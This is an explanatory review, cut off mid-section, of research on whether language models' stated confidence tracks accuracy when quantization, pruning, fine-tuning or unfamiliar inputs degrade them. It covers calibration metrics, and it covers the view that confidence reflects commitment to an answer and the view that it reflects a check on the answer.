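# Does a language model's stated confidence fall when its reasoning is degraded?

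## What stated confidence, calibration and degraded reasoning mean

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every token that could come next. When asked how sure it is of an answer, it gives a number or a phrase, such as "80%" or "fairly confident". People and automated systems use this stated confidence to decide whether to accept the answer or review it, which makes sense only if the confidence is lower when the answers are worse.

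A *degradation* is any change to a model or its inputs that lowers the accuracy of its answers. This can happen when engineers compress a model to fit cheaper hardware, developers train it further on flawed data, or users ask it questions unlike any in its training. If the model's stated confidence falls along with its accuracy, the people relying on it get a warning. *Decoupling* occurs when accuracy falls but stated confidence stays the same, rises, or falls by much less.

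There is little evidence on the largest commercial systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark scores but no measurement of how well confidence matched accuracy. Most of what researchers know comes from open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download, damage and retest.

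### Two things called confidence

*Stated confidence* is the estimate a model gives, as a number or in words, of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers also call it verbal or verbalized confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans gave an early demonstration in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), where they trained GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" under its answer to an arithmetic problem.

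*Answer probability* is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the answer it chose. The model need not mention it, and a user who sees only the text never learns it. For an answer y of T tokens to a question x, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

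Multiplying the token probabilities gives long answers low scores because they are long, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead. Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler method. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ without either being wrong. Lin and colleagues pointed out that token probabilities describe a string of text, while a person who says "I'm 90% sure" is talking about a claim. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" make the same claim, but the model's probability is divided among them, so each may have a low probability even on a question the model nearly always gets right.

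Good calibration in either stated confidence or answer probability doesn't guarantee it in the other. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, Terranova and colleagues found that answer probability matched accuracy best and stated numbers matched it worst. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which stated confidence was the better match for some models trained to follow instructions. For a fair comparison, the stated number, the probability and the right-or-wrong label must all refer to the answer the model gave, not to the reference answer in the dataset, a rule Kim and Kang (2026) set out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Even then, the probability changes with the text that precedes the answer.

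Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to extract information from these activations. A probe may detect signs of a likely error that neither the stated confidence nor the answer probability reflects.

Some papers report the model's confidence in the answer it chose, and others report the probability it gave to the correct answer. Degrading the model's reasoning can affect these two measures differently. Suppose a question has three options and A is correct. The intact model puts 90% on A, and the degraded model puts 90% on B and 5% on A. Confidence in the chosen answer stays at 90%, while the probability of the correct answer falls from 90% to 5%.

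*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar but much smaller effect. The study compressed four models of about 7 billion parameters each (BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA) and tested them on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. The average probability of the true ending fell in all four, from 56.8% to 53.7% in LLaMA and from 61.1% to 59.7% in Mistral. The average probability of the chosen ending stayed between 96% and 97%, never moving by more than about a third of a point, and was still about 95% when the choice was wrong. Confidence in the true answer therefore fell without the models becoming hesitant about the answers they chose. The probability of the true answer can't serve as a warning in everyday use, because computing it requires an answer key.

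### How a model gets worse

*Quantization* saves memory by storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take tens of thousands of values and a 4-bit weight only sixteen, so quantization keeps every weight but makes it less precise. GPTQ, a widely used method, quantizes the weights column by column and compensates for the rounding error as it goes.

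*Pruning* removes weights, attention layers or whole layers from a trained model. Wanda deletes the weights that contribute least, judged by the size of each weight times the strength of the signals reaching it. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it deletes. Other methods remove larger parts of the model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers from Mistral and Llama models. These layers let each token use information from the tokens before it.

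*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model is given and those used to train it or calibrate its confidence. The model's weights stay the same, but the inputs may differ in content, difficulty or both. Not every shift is a degradation. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then gave it problems with several right answers. Its median accuracy was 65% on the new problems, compared with 21% on the old ones, and its stated confidence on the new problems was too low.

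*Faulty fine-tuning* is further training that uses wrong, harmful or badly matched data, or that goes on for too long. Sound data can also cause some of the same damage. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, to recognise duplicate questions. Its internal representations of text from different sources became harder to tell apart. After three passes over the data, it gave its answers a probability close to 100% on Wikipedia text, where the task makes no sense.

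Compression degrades some of a language model's capabilities before others. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied seven kinds of damage, including Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, to eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and scored them on 16 short-answer tasks. The models lost facts with rare answers first. Their errors shifted toward more familiar answers. For example, when a damaged model named the wrong capital city, it usually named one that appears more often in a large text corpus than the right one. The wrong answers were fluent and in the requested form, so a reader would notice little wrong.

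They also correct accuracy for guessing, which matters for any claim about how far a model has fallen. With accuracy $a_0$ before the damage, $a_d$ after it, and $\kappa$ for pure guessing, the share of ability that survives is

$$c = \frac{a_d - \kappa}{a_0 - \kappa}$$

Guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, so a fall in accuracy from 88% to 60% is a fall from 63 to 35 points above chance. The model keeps about 56% of its above-chance accuracy, while dividing the raw scores gives 68% and understates the loss.

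Most of these experiments test "reasoning" only in a loose sense. They score short answers, many of which require a fact or a single inference, and treat lower accuracy as the sign of degradation. Long chains of reasoning may behave differently. In the same study, longer tasks did not keep their place in the order in which tasks failed, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

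### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

The usual measure of failure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence (ten bins is common), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

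$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the m-th bin and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in it. Zero is perfect.

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A tie counts as half, as Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*:

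$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $s^-$ that of the wrong one. A score of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the order counts. Add ten points to every confidence and AUROC stays the same, while ECE may change a great deal.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and says "90%" each time. Before it is damaged, it gets 88 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so ECE is |0.88 − 0.90| = 0.02, which most people would call excellent calibration. After the damage, it gets 60 right but still says "90%" each time, so ECE rises to |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

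AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the damage, because the model always states 90% confidence and every pairing of a correct answer with a wrong one is therefore a tie. There are 88 × 12 = 1,056 such pairs for the intact model and 60 × 40 = 2,400 for the damaged one. The constant 90% looked calibrated at first because it happened to be close to the intact model's accuracy of 88%, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones even before the damage.

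The example is exaggerated, but not wildly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B for their confidence on a large set of training problems. The models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

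ECE can also understate miscalibration when it is computed on pooled results from models in different condition. If a model states 60% throughout and has 50% accuracy at one stage of training and 70% at another, the pooled ECE is zero, while the ECE at each stage is 0.1. Pooling subjects has the same effect. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured the answer probabilities of LLaMA-65B on a test covering 57 subjects. The ECE was lower for the whole test than for most of the subjects, because overconfidence in some cancelled underconfidence in others. A model with a low ECE before it is damaged may therefore already be overconfident in some subjects.

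### What "untouched" can hide

The claim that damage leaves a model's confidence untouched may mean that average confidence does not change, that it falls too little to match the drop in accuracy, or that confidence no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table gives an invented example of each. In every case, the model gets 88 of 100 answers right before the damage, with an average confidence of about 90%, and 60 right after it. In the last two cases, its confidence before the damage also ranked right answers above wrong ones.

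| What happens to confidence | What the damaged model states | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average does not move | 90% on all 100 answers | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| It falls too little | 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 70% on 50 (20 right) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| It stops ranking answers | 70% on 50 answers (30 right), 50% on 50 (30 right) | 60% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The simplest form of decoupling between confidence and accuracy is when average stated confidence stays the same while degraded reasoning lowers accuracy. It is also the easiest form to detect, provided there are labelled answers to check against.

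Confidence that falls by less than accuracy is still decoupled, but it can be mistaken for healthy behaviour. Wang, Luo and colleagues found this in stated confidence on harder questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for well-calibrated confidence, then compared two mathematics tests. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. When Wang and Bagci damaged a model's weights, answer probability also tended to fall more slowly than accuracy, though they had not planned that analysis in advance. Confidence that is too high can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. In the second row of the table, the 70% answers contain three times as many errors as the 90% ones.

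Loss of ranking is a separate problem because it can occur even when average confidence falls with accuracy. In the last row, average confidence has fallen to 60%, matching accuracy, and ECE is the lowest of the three, but the answers given at 50% confidence are right just as often as those given at 70%. An overseer who checks only the answers where the model sounds unsure would therefore catch no more errors than one who checks the same number at random.

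Rescaling replaces each stated confidence value with the accuracy that answers at that value had in a labelled sample. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied four models and found that this cut the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, was between 0.53 and 0.60, and a rescaling that preserves order cannot raise it. A correction fitted before a model is damaged can also be wrong afterwards. In the 100-question example, a correction fitted to the intact model would change "90%" to 88%, and would still do so after the damage, when the right figure was 60%.

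### Four views of where the number comes from

Whether stated confidence should fall depends on what produces it, and there are four main views. On the commitment view, it reports how strongly the model favours its answer, so a degraded model that favours a wrong answer just as strongly will state the same confidence. On the checking view, it comes from a further assessment of the answer, so it falls only if the model can still make that assessment after the damage. On the training view, models learn during training how confident to sound, and they can go on sounding that confident after losing the ability that justified it. On the measurement view, much of the apparent gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the choice of prompt, score and test questions, and would shrink or change with different choices.

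## The view that stated confidence reports commitment to an answer

On the commitment view, a model's stated confidence reports how settled it is on the answer it has just given. The model has no answer key, so it has to base the number on something it can compute. In an intact model, this number may look much like an estimate of correctness, because the answers the model is most settled on are often right. But if damage leaves the model settled on wrong answers, on this view it would still state high confidence in them.

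### Which answers a model will stand by

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a design borrowed from animal research. In the original experiments, a rodent judges which smell dominates a mixture, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. In Kumaran's version, a model answers a question and then, in response to a separate prompt, rates how likely its answer is to be correct, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. Later it sees the question and its answer again, and either submits the answer to a fictitious user or abstains. The earlier prompts do not mention this choice.

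An estimate of correctness should predict abstention about as well as it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore compared two AUROCs:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The AUROC for abstention measures how well confidence ranks the answers a model later submits above those it later withholds. A positive Δ means confidence predicts the model's later choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

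Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B each took two multiple-choice tests, answering without reasoning first. For stated confidence on the ten-step scale, Δ was positive in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.13. The median for answer probability was 0.02. For example, on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 for correctness, barely better than guessing, and 0.80 for abstention. The AUROCs for its answer probability were 0.66 and 0.62, respectively. In four models that reason before answering, Δ for stated confidence was also positive in 15 of 16 combinations.

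A positive Δ is not proof of the commitment view. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. Confidence would then predict abstention perfectly, even if it were an imperfect estimate of correctness and nothing else. To deal with this, Kumaran used answer probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer, fitted a line predicting stated confidence from it, and kept the remainder:

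$$r = \text{stated confidence} - (\alpha + \beta \cdot \text{answer probability})$$

In the four models that answered without reasoning, the ten-step confidence rating with answer probability removed still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than guessing (0.49). Answer probability with stated confidence removed predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). So stated confidence added information to answer probability about whether the model would abstain, but almost none about whether its answer was correct.

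It remains possible that the model bases both its rating and its later choice on a single, often mistaken estimate of whether its answer is right. The same mistakes would then appear in both, and the remainder would predict abstention without predicting correctness, which is what Kumaran found. In several combinations the remainder was actually lower on correct answers, which Kumaran treats as evidence against this explanation. But subtracting a signal that tracks correctness better than stated confidence does can produce this pattern by itself. The experiment shows that stated confidence is associated with the model's later behaviour, but does not establish whether that behaviour reflects commitment or a poor self-assessment.

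Answer probability, which measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others, accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in the ten-step ratings. If stated confidence reports commitment, then, the commitment must form largely after the model has picked its answer. Kumaran's probes also support this. In Gemma 4 31B, activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, compared with 0.68 for activations recorded at the end of the question.

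### Swapping the answer

If confidence depends on what the model said, changing the answer in the transcript should change the confidence, whether or not the new answer is right. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wired for Overconfidence* on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. The model then rated the new answer as if it were its own.

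Changes in the model's stated confidence correlated with changes in a measure taken just before it writes the number, at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama. The measure is the average raw output score of high numbers (70 to 99) minus that of low numbers (0 to 30).

On some questions, inserting the correct answer made confidence fall sharply. Zhao and colleagues then tried other replacements on those questions, using Qwen2.5-3B and PopQA, a set of factual questions. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

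| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Average change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The true answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered its stated confidence slightly more than replacing it with a plausible wrong answer did. On these questions, the model stated high confidence only in the answer it had given.

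For this control, Zhao and colleagues kept only cases in which the true answer had sharply lowered confidence, and excluded those in which it raised confidence. The control therefore shows that correctness does not cause the collapse when it happens, but not that correctness has no effect on confidence in general. It also covers only one small model on one dataset.

Their analysis of the model's internal components is more directly relevant to damage. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, raised stated confidence, and the group was largely the same across three question sets. Weakening its influence cut the ECE of stated confidence on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. Zhao and colleagues also traced the components that retrieve the factual answer in Qwen. The two groups shared only about three of their ten most important components.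 Damage could therefore impair the retrieval of facts without affecting the components that raise confidence, though the study didn't test this.

### Whose answer it appears to be

In the swapping experiment, every answer appeared in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instead placed an answer to a multiple-choice question either in the model's turn or in the user's message. They then asked six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, how likely the answer was to be correct.

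Models stated more confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average rise was 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The rise in stated percentages varied widely by model. It was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 11 for GPT-5.2 (the only commercial model tested), and 35 for Qwen3 30B. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for part of the effect.

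This result supports a weaker claim than the commitment view needs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including those the model would never have picked. The rise in confidence therefore comes from an answer's position in the conversation and doesn't require the model to have settled on it. A degraded model's wrong answers will also appear in its own turn, so they may get the same rise.

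Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, report a result that fits the view less well. If stated confidence reports commitment to an answer, it ought to depend on what the answer is. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities of each possible confidence rating. These probabilities often barely changed from one answer to the next. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still stated high confidence when the researchers blanked out the answer.

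Sampling partly explains the conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who studied questions on which a swap had moved confidence a lot, while Seo and colleagues looked across whole question sets. Together, the two studies suggest that stated confidence starts from a high default and responds to the particular answer only on some questions. The number of turns in a conversation can also affect it. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of repeated questioning, most of the change in stated confidence came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and followed the number of turns, not the evidence.

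Seo and colleagues also showed that training can reduce answer-independence. They trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers, rewarding a difference in confidence between the two. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC of stated confidence on the trivia questions rose from 0.53 to 0.77, while accuracy hardly changed. After training, stated confidence fell when the researchers blanked out the answer.

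### How reasoning settles an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and commitment to an answer can also build up during that reasoning. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. As the written reasoning approaches a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it, so its probability rises whether or not it is right. In one example, a model settled on "3 inches" when the correct answer was 2, and the probability of "3 inches" rose as the reasoning went on.

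To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written about photographs and masked every mention of its final answer. They then recomputed the probability of that same answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect:

| What came before the answer | Ranking score |
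|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with random words masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored most of the lost ranking, while masking the same number of random tokens restored little. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, reasoning cut the ranking score of the same model's answer probability from 0.432 to 0.219, even though it raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%.

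These results concern answer probability. Welch and colleagues also asked the models whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes", which is closer to stated confidence. This probability did not rise systematically with reasoning. A reasoning trace can therefore commit a model to an answer without making it more confident that the answer is correct, so the study is not direct evidence about the confidence numbers that models state.

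### Objections

These experiments changed the prompt, the transcript or the activations of working models, or trained them to state confidence better. None of the experiments damaged a model. They give reasons to expect confidence to persist after accuracy falls, but they don't test whether a degraded model stays committed to its answers.

Commitment may also be evidence of correctness. Every model Kumaran tested abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by between 3 and 26 percentage points. Agreement among repeated answers, another sign of commitment, can also indicate correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, though with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. Welch and colleagues found that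 agreement predicted correctness better on MathVista when the model reasoned, with their ranking score rising from 0.345 to 0.684. If degraded reasoning makes a model's answers vary more, its commitment should weaken, and the commitment view predicts that its stated confidence will then fall.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects more than consistency. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. On six of the 17 errors, all the samples agreed on the wrong answer. If stated confidence measured only how reliably a model repeats its answer, it could not have done so much better than agreement. But 17 errors are few, and easy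 trivia is the most favorable setting for stated confidence.

### What the view predicts for a degraded model

Damage to a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy by making it settle on a wrong answer as firmly as it once settled on the right one. On the commitment view, its stated confidence should then stay high. Confidence should fall if accuracy drops because the damage instead scatters the model's answers, so that it settles on none.

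| Degradation | Confidence should stay high when | Confidence should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | rounding turns a firm right answer into a firm wrong one | rounding leaves several answers nearly tied |
| Pruning | a more familiar wrong answer replaces a lost fact | the model no longer produces any answer consistently |
| Unfamiliar or poor inputs | the input brings up a ready answer, or reasoning converges on one | no answer stands out |
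| Faulty fine-tuning | training repeats wrong answers until the model gives them reliably | the training examples contradict one another |

The severity of the degradation should matter too. Light quantization ought mainly to change answers that were close calls. The model was never strongly committed to those answers, so its stated confidence in them should be modest and still useful as a warning. Fine-tuning on consistent wrong answers is the most dangerous case, because it trains the model to produce the errors and to be committed to them.

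Two findings from compressed models fit the redirecting pattern. Wang and Bagci saw errors shift toward familiar answers, and Proskurina and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen answer hardly changed. Both studies measured answer probability, which in Kumaran's models had little in common with stated confidence. A proper test would repeat Kumaran's procedure on a model before and after damaging it. If stated confidence fell with accuracy while the model kept submitting its wrong answers as often as before, that would count against the commitment view.

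## The view that stated confidence comes from a check on the answer

On the checking view, language models can assess an answer after producing it, and their stated confidence draws on that assessment. Similarly, a person who can't recall a name can still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong. If this view is right, damage that causes more wrong answers should lower stated confidence at least somewhat, as long as the model can still detect some of its errors.

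### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Early evidence came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then judge whether each answer was true or false. They measured the probability a model gave to "True", which they called P(True). This differs from stated confidence because the model never gives a number for its confidence, and from answer probability because it is the probability of the verdict "True" rather than of the answer itself.

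P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, helped separate right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming, and larger models did this better. But the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples. Showing a model several of its other answers to the same question before asking it to judge one also helped.

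Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they could answer it, called P(IK) for "I know". Models trained on trivia still tended to give higher probabilities to the arithmetic, story-completion and programming questions they would get right, but their probabilities on these unfamiliar tasks were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source document or a useful hint, so it responded to the available evidence as well as to the topic.

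### Where the model makes the assessment

These experiments asked for a verdict, so they don't show whether models assess their answers without being asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this inside Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. The model gave its rating on the same ten-step scale as in Kumaran's abstention experiment, with no written reasoning.

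The line break matters because these models' activations at each position can draw on earlier text but not on later text. At the line break, the model has processed its whole answer but not the request for a rating, so any information about confidence there comes from an assessment it makes without being asked.

The researchers averaged the line-break activations for 25 answers with the highest rating and subtracted the average for 25 with the lowest. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. The same treatment worked best in layers 30 to 35 when applied at the last position before the rating, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to that position. It had no effect at the position just after the line break.

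They then blanked out the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions, and confidence dropped to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations in a single layer at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them one position later recovered none.

These results could still mean that the line break stores the answer itself, and that the model works out its confidence from it later. To test that, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues took the line-break activations from a question with a low rating and inserted them into one with a high rating, leaving the text of the question and answer unchanged. The rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which measured the disruption caused by inserting activations from any other question. The swaps therefore transferred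 information about confidence.

Finally, they blocked the links between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the links from the question and answer to the last position changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the link from the line break to the last position changed about 21%. Blocking the link from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. Most ratings stayed the same each time, so the route from the answer through the line break to the last position can't be the only one.

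The assessment also contains more than answer probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The researchers then measured how much the line-break activations added:

$$R^2_{\text{added}} = R^2_{\text{probabilities and activations}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

The result was 38%. Interventions at the position where the model begins its answer did not change the rating, which is further evidence that answering and assessing are partly separate.

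But even with the additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The 38% describes what the model says about its answers, and Kumaran's abstention experiment suggests that some of it may be commitment.

### Whether the check catches errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides better evidence for a real check. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. The confidence it had stated at an earlier stage predicted which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.74), while answer probability was no better than guessing (0.48).

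A model that was simply less committed to its wrong answers might produce the same pattern. But weak commitment is a harder way to explain why the model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it answered a second time. It gave its most probable answer both times and had received no new facts. Weak commitment could make a model drop an answer, but wouldn't by itself supply the right one. The change of prompt may account for some of the gain.

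The check still approved 68% of the wrong answers. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers, Gemma caught them more easily and had a weaker bias toward approval. Its own errors are harder to catch because they are the wrong answers it found most plausible.

This leniency limits how much warning even an undamaged check can give. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *h* the share of right answers the check approves and *f* the share of wrong answers it approves. The share of all answers approved is

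$$E = a h + (1 - a) f$$

so each one-point fall in accuracy lowers approval by *h* − *f* points. For Gemma, that is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30. Suppose damage reduced its accuracy from 75.5% to 50% and left the check as it was. Approval would fall only from about 91% to 83%. It would fall further if the new errors were cruder than the old ones, and less if the damage also made the check more lenient. These figures are for yes-or-no verdicts, but stated confidence should behave in the same way if it draws on the same assessment.

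### Scrambling the reasoning

A model that reasons in writing has more information for assessing its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues repeated their main tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Information about the confidence rating the model would later give increased during the written reasoning and peaked at the end. If this information reflects the quality of the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should lower the rating.

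Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which they had trained to assess themselves. The models learned from about 8,000 sample solutions, each ending in a short self-assessment and a confidence score from 0 to 10. In a second stage of training, a quarter of the reward depended on the score:

$$r = 1 - (p - c)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated confidence divided by ten, and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then randomly replaced words and numbers in the finished reasoning, kept the final answer, and had the model score it again. The table gives the average stated confidence before and after the replacements.

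| Model size | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 6.69 → 5.22 | 5.45 → 4.40 | 9.27 → 8.70 | 9.58 → 9.25 |
| 4B | 7.54 → 6.98 | 6.83 → 6.46 | 9.53 → 9.36 | 9.74 → 9.60 |
| 8B | 8.62 → 8.17 | 7.12 → 6.53 | 9.75 → 9.48 | 9.80 → 9.67 |

Confidence fell in all twelve cases, so it depended on something besides the final answer. When Sun and colleagues split the results by whether the answer was right, confidence fell in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the 4B model's correct answers on AIME, for which confidence rose from 9.08 to 9.12. In ten of the twelve cases, confidence fell further for wrong answers than for right ones, perhaps because the models could confirm some right answers without the reasoning.

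Most of the falls in confidence were small, though. The 8B model still rated its school-mathematics answers 9.67 out of 10 on average after the scrambling. Random substitutions are also much cruder than the fluent mistakes that a compressed model tends to make. And the models had learned from sample self-assessments produced by a prompt that called for lower scores when the reasoning contained contradictions, abrupt changes of approach or repeated use of "Wait". They may have learned to notice disorder in the text without learning to find errors.

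Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce even this limited check on the answer. Sun and colleagues trained matching models on correct answers alone. When asked for a confidence score, these models gave one on only 5% to 6% of the AIME problems. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.47 and 0.51, which is about chance level, so there was hardly any check that scrambling could disrupt.

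Other reasoning models do better without training aimed at confidence. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied stated confidence in eight models with at least 14 billion parameters. On difficult science questions, accuracy and stated confidence were both lower when the reasoning was longer, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Length itself probably doesn't lower confidence, since *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports no consistent association between changes in reasoning length and changes in confidence. Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so they could be responding to the difficulty of the question rather than to flaws in their reasoning.

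Zeng and colleagues also compared related models with 32 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.81 for a version trained on another model's reasoning, and 0.93 after further reinforcement learning. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, it was between 0.61 and 0.62 for all three. This would be expected if the check works mainly on written reasoning, because there is little to check when a question requires only a single fact. The two reasoning models declined to answer 76 and 63 of the factual questions, compared with 2,492 for Qwen2.5-32B, with little or no gain in accuracy.

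### When the answer does not depend on the steps

A check on written reasoning is useful only if the reasoning has something to do with the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time in reasoning that led to correct answers, and deleted the steps after it. They measured the margin *m*, the gap between the output score of the correct answer and that of its best rival, and calculated the percentage lost:

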